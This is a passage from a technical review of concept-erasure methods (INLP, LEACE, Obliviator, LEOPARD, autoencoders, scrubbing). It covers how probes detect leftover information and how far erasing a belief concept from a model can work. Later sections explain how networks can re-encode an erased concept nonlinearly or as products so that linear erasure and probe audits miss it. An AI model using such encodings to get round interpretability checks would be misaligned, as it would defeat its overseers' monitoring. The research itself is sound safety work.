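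One comparison on frozen BERT representations tested a new erasure method against several earlier ones, including INLP and some nonlinear erasers. Even after the best of the earlier methods, a probe beat the majority-class rate by 8 points for gender in biographies, and by 9 and 12 points for dialect in two collections of tweets, so INLP must have left at least that much. The same general pattern appeared in experiments by He and colleagues on photographs and chest X-rays, where neural networks recovered much more than linear probes after LEACE.

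### Personal identity in brain recordings

Gender and dialect have only two or three values in these experiments, so LEACE removes very few dimensions. In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) erased a concept with many more values, the identity of the person being recorded. They studied LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE, three networks trained on large collections of electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They wanted to know whether the networks' predictions about stress or dementia might depend on recognising individual people.

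The experiments used four datasets of 17 to 65 people each. With 36 people, LEACE removes 35 of the 200 dimensions in LaBraM and CBraMod, and 35 of the 512 in REVE. Before erasure, a linear probe could usually identify the person from the representation of a five-second recording. Afterward, the linear probe's accuracy was at or below chance for all three networks on all four datasets.

A probe with one hidden layer was also close to chance on LaBraM and CBraMod, but not always on REVE. On a sleep-deprivation dataset with 36 people, the probe on REVE identified the right person 56.4% of the time after LEACE, compared with 2.8% for guessing. On a stress dataset with 17 people, it was right 40.0% of the time. REVE's design differs from those of the other two networks in at least five ways, so the experiment cannot show which difference is responsible.

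Accuracy on REVE was only 3.3% for a mental-arithmetic dataset, which also has 36 people. The probe may just have had too few examples to learn from, since that dataset has 1,707 short recordings and the sleep dataset has 4,207.

On the mental-arithmetic data, the linear probe's accuracy after the edit was 0.0% for all three networks, which is suspiciously below the 2.8% expected from guessing. A likely reason is that Lin and colleagues fitted the eraser on all the recordings, including those on which they tested the probe. LEACE makes every person's overall average the same. If a person's training recordings then lie slightly to one side of the common average, their test recordings must lie to the other side, and the probe makes systematic errors. The same effect could have lowered the neural-network probe's scores, a few of which are also below chance. The results for LaBraM and CBraMod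 are therefore weak evidence that the edit removed identity completely.

Erasing identity also made it easier to tell whether a person was resting or calculating. In the mental-arithmetic dataset, accuracy at this task rose by 6 to 12 points after the edit. Each person contributed one recording in each state, so identity was unrelated to state, and most of what LEACE removed was irrelevant variation. We should not expect the same benefit from removing b, because in most stories b is correlated with the facts that the network needs to keep.

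The table gives the main results as percentages. A dash means the probe has no published figure for that experiment. "Guessing" is the majority-class rate, or one divided by the number of classes when they are equally common.

| Representations | Erased concept | Method | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after | Neural network, before | Neural network, after | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
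| GloVe word vectors | Gender | INLP, 35 rounds | 100 | 49.3 | – | 85.0 | 50 |
| GloVe word vectors | Gender | LEACE | – | – | 100 | 96.3 | 50 |
| GloVe word vectors | Male, female or neutral | LEACE | – | – | 100 | 81.1 | 33.3 |
| BERT, biographies | Gender | LEACE | – | chance | 99.4 | 98.6 | 53.5 |
| DeepMoji (a network for tweets) | Dialect | LEACE | – | – | 88.0 | 84.5 | 50 |
| REVE, sleep deprivation | Identity, 36 people | LEACE | 97.3 | 1.1 | – | 56.4 | 2.8 |
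| REVE, stress | Identity, 17 people | LEACE | 98.0 | 5.3 | – | 40.0 | 5.9 |
| REVE, dementia | Identity, 65 people | LEACE | 99.4 | 0.6 | – | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| REVE, mental arithmetic | Identity, 36 people | LEACE | 99.5 | 0.0 | – | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| CBraMod, sleep deprivation | Identity, 36 people | LEACE | 73.2 | 0.4 | – | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| LaBraM, sleep deprivation | Identity, 36 people | LEACE | 73.2 | 0.1 | – | 4.3 | 2.8 |

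### What a probe score can establish

A probe that succeeds on new examples proves that the information is present. If the edited vectors were independent of gender, a probe could beat the majority-class rate only by luck. With almost 100,000 test biographies, luck would rarely add more than a fraction of a percentage point. The probe's 98.6% accuracy therefore shows that BERT's vectors still contain gender information after LEACE.

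A probe's failure to recover an erased attribute is much weaker evidence than a success. After applying INLP to word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues tested a type of SVM that Gonen and Goldberg had used, and its accuracy was at chance, but a neural network reached 85.0% on the same vectors.

Akbari and colleagues got the opposite result. After they edited representations with a simplified version of their method, their neural networks were at chance while one of their SVMs reached about 80%. When they reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the networks, the networks did about as well as the SVM. The information had still been present after the edit, but the networks had not learned to detect it the first time. An auditor who used only one type of probe would have wrongly approved one of these two edits.

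Akbari and colleagues suggest also checking whether a flexible probe can fit its own training examples. If it can't, examples with different labels probably overlap, which is better evidence of erasure than poor accuracy on new examples. If it can, that is only weak evidence that the information remains, since the probe may have memorised the examples.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. In BERT, linear probes identify parts of speech best from the earlier layers. But when Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer at a time, erasing it from layer 11 of 12 harmed word prediction most.

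After LEACE, Saillenfest and Lemberger's neural network probe could still identify the dialect of the tweets with 84.5% accuracy. But when they trained a neural network to classify sentiment after the edit, the difference between the two dialects in how often it predicted "happy" fell from about 13 percentage points to 8.5. Ravfogel and colleagues likewise reported that R-LACE reduced bias in deep nonlinear classifiers, although the edit is linear.

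So a linear edit can change what a classifier does while leaving the concept easy for a dedicated probe to recover. In the balanced tweets, dialect does not predict sentiment, so training does little to make the classifier recover it. But a network that predicts what people will do can usually do better with information about their beliefs. Training would then push its later layers to recover b from whatever the edit left, much as it pushes a probe.

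## What erasure against nonlinear probes achieves and costs

Neural networks can usually still predict gender after a linear edit, so several groups have built erasers meant to stop nonlinear probes too. The best of these now bring such probes close to chance accuracy. How much useful information they also destroy depends heavily on how that information is related to the erased concept.

### Linear erasure in a kernel's feature space

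One approach applies the linear methods in a different space, defined by a *kernel*, which is a formula for the similarity of two points. Using a kernel is equivalent to replacing each point with a longer list of features computed from its coordinates. With a polynomial kernel of degree 2, the features include squares and products of the coordinates, so a linear predictor that uses them can depend on b·r.

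Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, ran the R-LACE game on such features. To get ordinary word vectors at the end, they also trained a small neural network to produce vectors whose features resembled the edited ones. They hoped to find a single kernel with which removing gender would stop every nonlinear probe.

Erasing gender from GloVe word vectors with kernel methods lowered the accuracy of classifiers that matched the eraser, but other nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender. Before the edit, classifiers with every kernel could tell male from female words with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, a classifier using the same kernel and settings as the eraser averaged 59% for polynomial kernels, 69% for Gaussian kernels and 75% for Laplace kernels. But a polynomial classifier with different settings still reached 98%, and a neural network with one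 hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used, including the linear one.

The balanced marble stories, where x = (b, r), show why this happens. With the features b, r and b·r, linear erasure of f deletes only b·r, which a probe can compute again from b and r. Akbari and colleagues make the same objection to kernelized erasure in general, including kSAL, the kernel version of SAL. These methods guard only against linear predictors in one feature space, which would be enough if the features were roughly Gaussian.

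The other difficulty is mapping the features back to two numbers. No point has first coordinate b, second coordinate r and a product of zero, so the network that maps the features back can only approximate them. This may be part of why even probes using the matching kernel often did better than chance.

### Measuring every kind of dependence at once

The *Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (HSIC) measures how strongly smooth functions of the representation covary with functions of the label. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, it is zero only if the representation and the label are statistically independent, in which case no probe can predict the label better than guessing.

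To estimate HSIC, one compares all pairs of examples and checks whether pairs with the same label have more similar representations. In the balanced stories, let the similarity of two points at distance d be e^(−d²/4). Two stories with the same f are either identical (similarity 1) or at opposite corners of the square (0.14), so their average similarity is 0.57. Two stories with different f are always at neighbouring corners, with similarity 0.37. HSIC here is a quarter of the difference between 0.57 and 0.37, or 0.05.

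If we instead use the linear kernel, which measures similarity as the sum of the products of the coordinates, both averages are zero, so HSIC is zero. That is why LEACE found nothing to remove from these stories. Deleting b makes HSIC zero with the Gaussian kernel too, because both averages are then 0.68.

Akbari and colleagues built their eraser, Obliviator, around HSIC. It works in rounds of two steps:

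1. Train a small neural network, the encoder, to transform the representation. The training lowers the HSIC between the output and the concept while keeping it high between the output and both the original representation and the input to this round. If labels for a task are available, it also keeps the HSIC with those high.
2. Search for smooth functions of the encoder's output that covary strongly with the information to be kept and not at all with the concept. The values of these functions are the input to the next round.

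Training in multiple rounds matters because when the researchers trained one encoder in a single step, accuracy at predicting gender fell at first but then levelled off above chance, even with a deeper encoder.

Obliviator reduced the accuracy of the researchers' strongest probe to near the majority-class rate on biographies and on two collections of tweets. With the best earlier method, accuracy stayed 8 to 12 percentage points above that rate when the language model was frozen, and 12 to 14 points above it when the researchers started from a model fine-tuned for the task. Some of the methods in the second comparison also retrained the language model to remove the concept.

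### What full erasure costs

Akbari and colleagues recorded task accuracy throughout the erasure process, which gives a curve of task accuracy against leakage. Using task labels preserved much more accuracy. For predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, erasing dialect reduced accuracy very little with task labels and noticeably more without them.

The loss in accuracy also depended on the language model. Erasing gender from GPT-2's representations of biographies reduced profession accuracy about as much as erasing it from BERT's, while the newer models Llama and DeepSeek gave better trade-offs. The researchers describe the loss as mild for DeepSeek when task labels were used. They conclude that the loss reflects what a particular model has learned to entangle, and not necessarily a link in the real world.

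That seems only partly right, because correlations in the data impose a cost of their own. In another experiment, they varied how strongly dialect was associated with sentiment and erased dialect until probes could identify it only 55% of the time:

| Happy tweets in African American English | Sad tweets in African American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
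| 50% | 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 40% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 30% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 20% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of HSIC. But erasing a belief would cause a large loss even with unlimited data. Suppose Sally is right in 80% of stories, the two locations are equally common, and an edit has made the representation completely independent of her belief b. Any answer to "where is the marble?" based on that representation must be "box" with the same frequency q, whatever Sally believes.

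When Sally thinks the marble is in the box, it is there 80% of the time, so the answer is wrong in at least |0.8 − q| of those stories. When she thinks it is in the basket, it is in the box 20% of the time, so the answer is wrong in at least |q − 0.2| of those stories. These two error rates add up to at least 0.6, so their average is at least 0.3 and the answer can be right at most 70% of the time. If Sally is right in 95% of stories, the limit is 55%.

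The closer an eraser comes to hiding b completely, the more of r it must destroy. A linear eraser doesn't face this limit, because it leaves b recoverable.

### Making the class distributions match

Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, uses a simpler edit, an orthogonal projection chosen to minimise the *maximum mean discrepancy* between the classes. For two classes, the square of this discrepancy is the sum of the average similarities within each class, minus twice the average similarity between the classes. The squared discrepancy is proportional to HSIC for a two-valued concept. In the balanced stories, the squared discrepancy for f is 0.40, eight times the HSIC.

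This edit is linear, like LEACE, but it can defeat nonlinear probes by removing many more dimensions. The user chooses how many to keep. The method works better when LEACE first equalises the class averages and density matching then deals with the remaining differences.

Saillenfest and Lemberger kept 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions. A neural network's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing, while accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping only 50 dimensions brought both accuracies to 54.1%. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that a linear projection is poorly suited to concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly, because it must delete a large subspace to remove them.

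With f as the target, density matching does have something to remove from the balanced stories, but its objective does not favor keeping r over b.

### Rebuilding the representation from what is left

Simai and colleagues argue that Obliviator uses the wrong measure of what it preserves. Multiplying every number in a representation by 0.1 loses no information, but it can greatly change the representation's HSIC with the original. They replace the preservation part of the objective with reconstruction.

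In the *conditional autoencoder*, the encoder turns x into a code x′, and the decoder rebuilds x from x′ and the concept label. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between x′ and the concept. When the concept is gender, the decoder already receives the person's gender, so including it in x′ would increase the penalty without improving the reconstruction.

The theorem behind the method is short. If x′ is independent of the concept z, the information it keeps about x is

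I(x′; x) = H(x | z) − H(x | x′, z)

The last term is the uncertainty about x that remains given both the code and the concept. Perfect reconstruction makes it zero, so x′ keeps H(x | z) bits, the most any perfect eraser can keep. The two parts of the training objective therefore correspond to the two conditions for optimal erasure.

The method did well in practice. The table compares it with Obliviator at similar gender accuracy, where guessing gives 53.7%. The ranges for Obliviator cover the versions with and without task labels, which the autoencoder did not use.

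| Representations | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession before | Profession, Obliviator | Profession, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 80.5% | 56–61% | about 74% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | – | 56–65% | about 70% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 84.8% | 50–70% | about 76% |
| Llama | about 63% | 83.4% | 66–74% | about 81% |

LEOPARD and the other earlier methods either left considerably more gender information in BERT's representations or lost substantially more profession accuracy. Simai and colleagues used a probe with five hidden layers and warn that the smaller probes common in earlier work understate leakage. They also trained five versions of each method and reported the one with the best trade-off, so a typical run would probably do a little worse.

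The profession accuracy Obliviator kept on DeepSeek varied widely. It was higher than on BERT at the top of the range, presumably with task labels, but lower at the bottom. This complicates the idea that erasure loses less task accuracy on better models.

### The trained network does not meet the conditions

Training may not find an encoder that meets both of the theorem's conditions, and Akbari and colleagues describe a theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

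Some dependence on dialect remained after the autoencoder's edit. On tweets labelled for mentions, where guessing dialect gives 50.1% accuracy, a four-layer neural network reached 52.9%, but a classifier that looks up the most similar examples reached 57.3%. Simai and colleagues tested independence directly by comparing the HSIC on unseen tweets with its value after randomly shuffling the labels. With 1,000 tweets, the test detected no dependence in any of 20 samples. With 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples from the tweets labelled for mentions and in 10 of 20 from those labelled for sentiment.

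The leak is small enough that an outside attacker would need thousands of labelled examples to confirm it. But language models train on far more text than that, so if the later layers kept training after the edit, they could learn to use even a weak trace.

A separate result covers preservation when reconstruction is imperfect. If the information to be kept can be recovered stably from x, a small reconstruction error implies a small error in recovering that information from the code and the concept label. The result doesn't bound leakage, because it doesn't require independence.

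### What survives when the concept is a belief

The theorem also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in x. Simai and colleagues tested violations of this assumption with artificial data, in which the rest of x was three independent, normally distributed numbers. The concept had four values and depended on the first number with strength α, between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the first number completely determined the concept.

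The probe stayed at chance for every α. The encoder kept the second and third numbers almost perfectly and lost the first gradually; most of it was still recoverable at α = 0.5. This is encouraging for erasing concepts that overlap only slightly with useful information.

The result is less encouraging for beliefs about where things are. The first number in the simulation was continuous, so even at α = 1 the encoder could discard which quarter of the range the number fell in and keep its position within that quarter. The marble's location has only two values, so there is no finer detail to keep.

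When b is erased from x = (b, r) in the stories where Sally is right 80% of the time, an encoder can satisfy both of the theorem's conditions by outputting f, which marks whether she is mistaken. Sally is mistaken in 20% of stories whether she thinks "box" or "basket", so f is independent of b. A decoder given f and b can compute r, so reconstruction is perfect. By the theorem, no edit independent of b keeps more information.

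But f alone gives no information about where the marble is, so the optimal eraser for Sally's belief deletes the marble's location and keeps only whether she is mistaken. Apart from trivial relabelling, f is the only output of a deterministic encoder that is independent of b and carries any information. The theorem's assumption holds, since b and f are independent and together determine x, but the "everything else" that the eraser preserves is f rather than r.

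Balancing the stories doesn't fully solve this, because r and f are then both independent of b, and either one allows perfect reconstruction. A better training set would make b independent of r while putting the marble in the box 75% of the time. Sally would then be wrong 25% of the time when she thinks "box" and 75% of the time when she thinks "basket", so f would depend on b and the encoder would have to keep r. On ordinary stories, someone could still guess b from r, but no eraser that keeps r can avoid that.

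A real representation contains more than two labels, so a trained encoder might find a mixture of these solutions. Still, the training objective rewards storing r in a form that is useful only to someone who knows b, and f is the simplest such form. An engineer using this method on beliefs should probe the output for r and f as well as b. HSIC and density matching could also be applied separately to stories with the same r, which would target conditional leakage directly, but the published versions of these three methods aim for independence over the whole population.

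### From offline edits to a working model

The main experiments with these methods edit stored representations and then train new classifiers on them. But a language model's later layers were trained on activations in the original format. Obliviator outputs a new set of features, and the autoencoder's code has 512 numbers, while BERT's representations have 768. LEOPARD stays in the original space but removes variation along most of its dimensions.

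The autoencoder can return the codes to the original format by decoding them all with the same label, for example as if Sally always thought "basket". Because the label is fixed, the output depends only on the code and can't reveal more about b than the code does.

Simai and colleagues tried this kind of erasure on toxicity in Qwen2.5-7B, a language model. At every generation step, they replaced the activations just before the output layer with versions decoded as non-toxic. New probes could then identify toxic prompts 77.1% of the time, down from 86.8%. Chance was 50%, but the prompt's topic alone was enough to reach 71.4%, so much of the remaining signal may have reflected topic.

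However, the model's writing deteriorated severely. Its *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, rose from 3.4 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding with the correct label did similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error, not the removal of toxicity. Using a code four times as large and training on more positions in the prompt reduced perplexity to 10.9.

To get fluent text, the researchers kept the original activation and added only the difference between its "non-toxic" and "toxic" reconstructions. At one setting, this more than halved toxicity, with a perplexity of 3.8. But this method steers the model, and the theorem doesn't cover it because the original activation is still there.

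They edited the last layer because later attention to unedited positions partly undoes an edit made earlier. An eraser for beliefs would have to act before the last layer, since the model may already have used the belief by then. It would have to edit every position and layer where b could appear, with reconstruction errors small enough that dozens of successive edits don't ruin the activations. It would also need belief labels for each of those places, for every person in the text and every question about what they think.

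Such an eraser may also have to compute the concept it removes. The perfect erasers in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* apply a different map to each class, so they must first determine which class a representation belongs to. The encoder that outputs f has to compare Sally's belief with reality. A network built to contain no information about people's beliefs would then have components at every layer that compute those beliefs, and its safety would depend on those components passing on none of the results.

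## What erasure does inside running and training networks

Editing a language model's activations changes the input to its later layers. Those layers may fail on inputs unlike any in training, or they may recompute the erased concept. If training continues, the weights can also adapt to the edit.

### Amnesic probing and its controls

In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues used on BERT, researchers erase a concept at one layer, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the network does at its task.

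Almost any edit does some harm, so the method has two controls. One removes the same number of random directions. The other restores the erased label by attaching a vector that encodes it and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the damage.

These controls exposed problems with INLP. To erase each word's grammatical role (subject, object and so on, 41 labels in all), INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, but removing 738 random directions cut it to 12%. Giving the labels back to the model raised accuracy only to 74%.

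In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with erasure methods that change the representations less. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after edits to BERT's final representations. The unedited model scores 94.1%. INLP's directions partly overlap, so they can outnumber the dimensions they remove.

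| Erased concept | Directions, INLP | INLP | Random, same number | Directions, LEACE | LEACE | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP, random edits did more harm than the real edits for two of the three concepts, so the experiment could not show that BERT used either of those two. With LEACE, the real edits always did more harm than the random ones. The results come from single runs, but most of the differences are large.

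The estimates of how much BERT relies on each concept also changed. Erasing coarse parts of speech with INLP lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points in the original study, while erasing them with LEACE lowered it by 4 here. Most of the original drop therefore probably came from removing unrelated information, although the extra directions INLP erased may also have contained nonlinear information about parts of speech that LEACE left in place.

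Erasure harms the prediction of some words much more than others. When Elazar and colleagues masked each word and erased coarse part-of-speech information, BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". An average over all words would hide this unevenness, and an average over all questions about a story could hide the loss of the few answers that depend on a belief.

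### Which layer uses the concept

Researchers can also erase a concept at an earlier layer and let the rest of the network run. Erasing parts of speech from BERT with LEACE, which removed 17 dimensions, did the most harm at layer 11. *LEACE* reports the largest effect at layer 6 for INLP, which removed 360 dimensions. From the INLP result alone, one would conclude that BERT uses parts of speech mainly in its middle layers.

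The choice of eraser isn't the whole explanation, because Elazar and colleagues used INLP and also found the largest effect at layer 11, a loss of 41 points. They subtracted the effect of an equally large random edit, which may have cancelled much of the general damage. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, the most important layers were layer 12 and those around layer 3. Which layer matters most therefore depends on the eraser, the baseline and the task, and there may likewise be no single layer where a model uses beliefs.

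### When the network never used the concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that amnesic probing can make a network appear to use a concept when it doesn't. This can happen because the probe that INLP trains may give weight to coordinates that belong to the main task, even if another group of coordinates separates the concept's two values perfectly.

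A classifier trained to detect the concept can also rely on the task coordinates, because common training methods favour a wide margin, meaning a large distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. If the task coordinates agree with the concept on those examples, using those coordinates as well widens the margin. The projection then mixes the concept into the task coordinates, and further rounds of projection can eventually remove everything.

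To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the concept was useless for the task. One classifier predicted whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". They trained it on examples that either all contained negation words or all lacked them, froze it, and ran INLP on its representations. Whenever negation was correlated with contradiction in the data given to INLP, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. A researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

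Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial dataset where researchers could change the concept directly in the text, a partly edited classifier relied on the concept more than the original classifier did.

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that all probe-based methods fail in similar ways. LEACE doesn't train a probe, but a calculation shows that it can have the same problem when the concept and the task are correlated. Suppose that Sally is right about where the marble is in 95% of stories, that both locations are equally common, and that the representation is (b, r + noise), where the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. A frozen layer predicts the marble's location by checking whether the second number is positive. It doesn't use b, and it is right 98% of the time.

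Erasing b with LEACE turns the second number into r − 0.9b + noise. When Sally's belief is correct, the signal is only 0.1 from the cut-off, and the layer answers correctly 58% of the time. When her belief is wrong, the signal is 1.9 from the cut-off, and the layer almost always answers correctly. Overall accuracy falls to 60%, although the layer never used Sally's belief.

Neither control would reveal the error. Removing one random direction from a realistic representation with hundreds of dimensions would do almost no harm. Restoring b would let a retrained layer add 0.9b and recover r, returning accuracy to 98%. Fitting the eraser on balanced stories avoids this problem too, even if researchers then test the model on ordinary ones.

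### Later layers can restore what an edit removed

Elazar and colleagues also trained new probes on the layers after an edit. When every word was visible and they erased coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 percentage points. When they erased from the upper layers, it fell by 17 to 46 points, perhaps because fewer layers remained to restore the information.

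However, later layers don't always recover erased information. When they hid the word and erased its part of speech at layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, close to the 32% expected from guessing. A visible word largely determines its own part of speech, so later layers can easily recompute it. A hidden word's part of speech can be inferred only from context. Sally's belief is more like the visible word's part of speech, because the events that determine it are still in the story.

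*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) tracked recovery after a LEACE edit in more detail. The study examined AION-1, a model that takes in images and brightness measurements of galaxies. It investigated how the model predicts redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that indicates its distance. The researchers erased the concept of spatial extent, measured by how much of a galaxy's light falls outside a small circle at its centre.

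They applied LEACE after the first of the model's twelve blocks and probed every later stage for both quantities. The scores below are R², the share of variation that a linear probe predicts on new galaxies. The random-label eraser is a control fitted to shuffled values of spatial extent.

| Probe | Stage | No edit | LEACE on spatial extent | Random-label eraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial extent | After block 1 | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.902 |
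| Spatial extent | After the attention step of block 2 | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.912 |
| Redshift | After block 1 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| Redshift | End of the encoder | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

A probe could read the erased quantity, spatial extent, almost fully again after a single attention step. Redshift recovered only partly, so the edit had a lasting effect that an auditor who looked only at the spatial-extent probe would miss.

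The study doesn't show that the model recomputed spatial extent from scratch. Zhang and colleagues fitted LEACE to the average of the activations over all input positions, so LEACE's guarantee covers only that average. If spatial extent s appears as +s at one position and −s at another, the average is always zero and carries no information about s. An attention step that gives more weight to the first position then makes s readable in the average. Zhang and colleagues state that their measurements can't distinguish whether the model recomputed spatial extent or formed a different representation.

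Language models can also rebuild an erased belief, because attention copies information between positions. To prevent this, an eraser that acts at one layer and one position would have to act after the last point where the model could rebuild the belief but before the first point where the model uses it, and there may be no such point.

### Scrubbing every layer

Concept scrubbing tries to prevent this by applying LEACE at every layer. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited network wouldn't work, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at every later one. *LEACE* gives a sequential procedure:

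1. Collect the first layer's activations on labelled text.
2. Fit LEACE to them and apply the edit.
3. Run the next layer on the edited activations.
4. Fit a new LEACE edit to the result, and repeat until the last layer.

The published test removed part-of-speech information from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia. The researchers labelled the text with an automatic tagger, and used about four million tokens (words or pieces of words) to fit the edits and another four million to test them. The scores are in bits per byte, the average information needed to specify each byte of text given the model's predictions, so lower is better. The last column shows the score for a baseline that predicts each token using only how common it is.

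| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing part-of-speech information was very damaging and made both Pythia models worse than the baseline that ignores context. Removing random directions did almost nothing. SAL, which uses orthogonal projections, did more damage than LEACE in every model, so a study that used only SAL would have overestimated how much the models rely on part-of-speech information.

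*LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that language models depend heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. This conclusion is probably right, but the random control is rather weak. It removes the same random subspace at every layer, whereas scrubbing can remove a different subspace at each layer. Random directions also tend to contain little of the variation in the activations, and directions that separate nouns from verbs probably contain much more. A control that removed the same amount of variation as scrubbing would be fairer.

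The result is discouraging for removing beliefs while keeping a model working, although beliefs matter for far fewer words than parts of speech, which matter for nearly every word. *LEACE* calls for testing much narrower concepts and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

### What scrubbing leaves open

Scrubbing equalises the class averages at the input of every block, but each block is nonlinear, so it can decode any remaining nonlinear information about b and use it before the next edit.

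The concept may also survive because of where the edits are made. The published experiments edited the input to each block just after normalisation, a rescaling step. In these models, each block takes a normalised copy of a running total as input and adds its output to that total. Editing the copy removes nothing from the total, so the concept can remain in the network throughout, even though the edits stop each block from reading it linearly.

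A network could even pass a belief through every layer in a form that LEACE never removes. Let q be +1 or −1 according to some unrelated detail of the story, such as whether it takes place indoors, with both values equally common and independent of b. Suppose a block stores the product b·q, along with q itself. The average of b·q is zero whether Sally thinks "box" or "basket", so LEACE does not remove it. Because q² = 1, the next block can multiply b·q by q to get b, use it, and then store the belief as a product again.

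Training with scrubbing would favor this code if b helped predict the text, whereas training without scrubbing doesn't particularly favor it. *LEACE* suggests scrubbing during training to impose "conceptual constraints", but leaves open whether gradient-based training would get around them by encoding the concept in completely nonlinear ways.

### Adversaries during training

An older method also tried to remove concepts during training. While the main network trains, a small network called an *adversary* learns to predict the concept from the representation. The main network's encoder, which produces the representation, learns both to do its own task and to make the adversary fail.

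*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested this on tweets. The tasks were to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, and the concepts were the author's race (inferred from dialect), gender and age. All the labels were balanced, so guessing was right 50% of the time.

The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, which looked like success. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a fresh attacker with the same design as the adversary, on the same data:

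| Task | Concept | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some information about race and very little about gender or age. The attacker did better on representations of tweets that the encoder hadn't seen in training, at 59.7% for race in the sentiment task. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and groups of adversaries helped somewhat, but none removed all the information.

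A likely reason is that the encoder is trained only against the adversary's current weights, so it can keep changing how it represents the concept before the adversary learns to detect it. Kumar and colleagues identified another problem, which remains even if the adversary is fully trained. When the concept and the task are correlated, an encoder that keeps the concept can have a wider margin on the task than one that removes it, without changing the adversary's accuracy. Training may therefore produce an encoder that keeps the concept.

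LEACE would avoid the problem of an adversary that lags behind, since its edit can be calculated directly from the current activations. But it would still penalise only linear information, so an encoder could avoid the penalty by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

### Learning from linearly erased data

Whether that happens in practice depends partly on how well networks learn from data whose classes have equal averages. Networks usually learn simple differences between classes first. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) edited images of one class to match low-order statistics of another, such as the average value of each pixel. Early in training, image classifiers assigned the edited images to the other class. Later they became sensitive to more complex statistics and stopped doing so.

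The order is even clearer in artificial data. The two-layer networks in *Sliding down the stairs* (2024) learned differences in the mean first, then in the covariance, and then in higher-order statistics, with long plateaus in between. LEACE removes the differences in the mean, which networks normally learn first.

Quirke and Belrose used LEACE to erase linear information about the class label from the images in three datasets, then trained networks to predict that label. Erasure slowed learning and raised the final loss for every dataset and type of network. Making the networks wider hardly changed the effect. Linear erasure therefore does more than briefly delay learning, at least in image classification.

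Erasing differences in covariance as well gave much less predictable results. One method transforms each image according to its true class, so that all classes end up with the same mean and covariance. Two modern image networks learned very slowly from the transformed images at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss dropped sharply and ended up lower than on the original images. The class-specific transformations had left traces of the label in higher-order statistics, and the networks learned to use them. An eraser for beliefs that uses the true belief label during the edit could backfire in the same way.

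Networks can also learn to distinguish classes that have the same means and covariances. In *Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (2023), the classes differed only in statistics of the fourth order and above. Theory suggests that the number of examples efficient algorithms need grows roughly as d² for inputs with d dimensions, and neural networks matched this prediction. For d = 4,096, a typical size for a language model's activations, d² is about 17 million. This calculation ignores constant factors and assumes that the result applies to language models, but they train on trillions of tokens, so lack of data may not be much of an obstacle.

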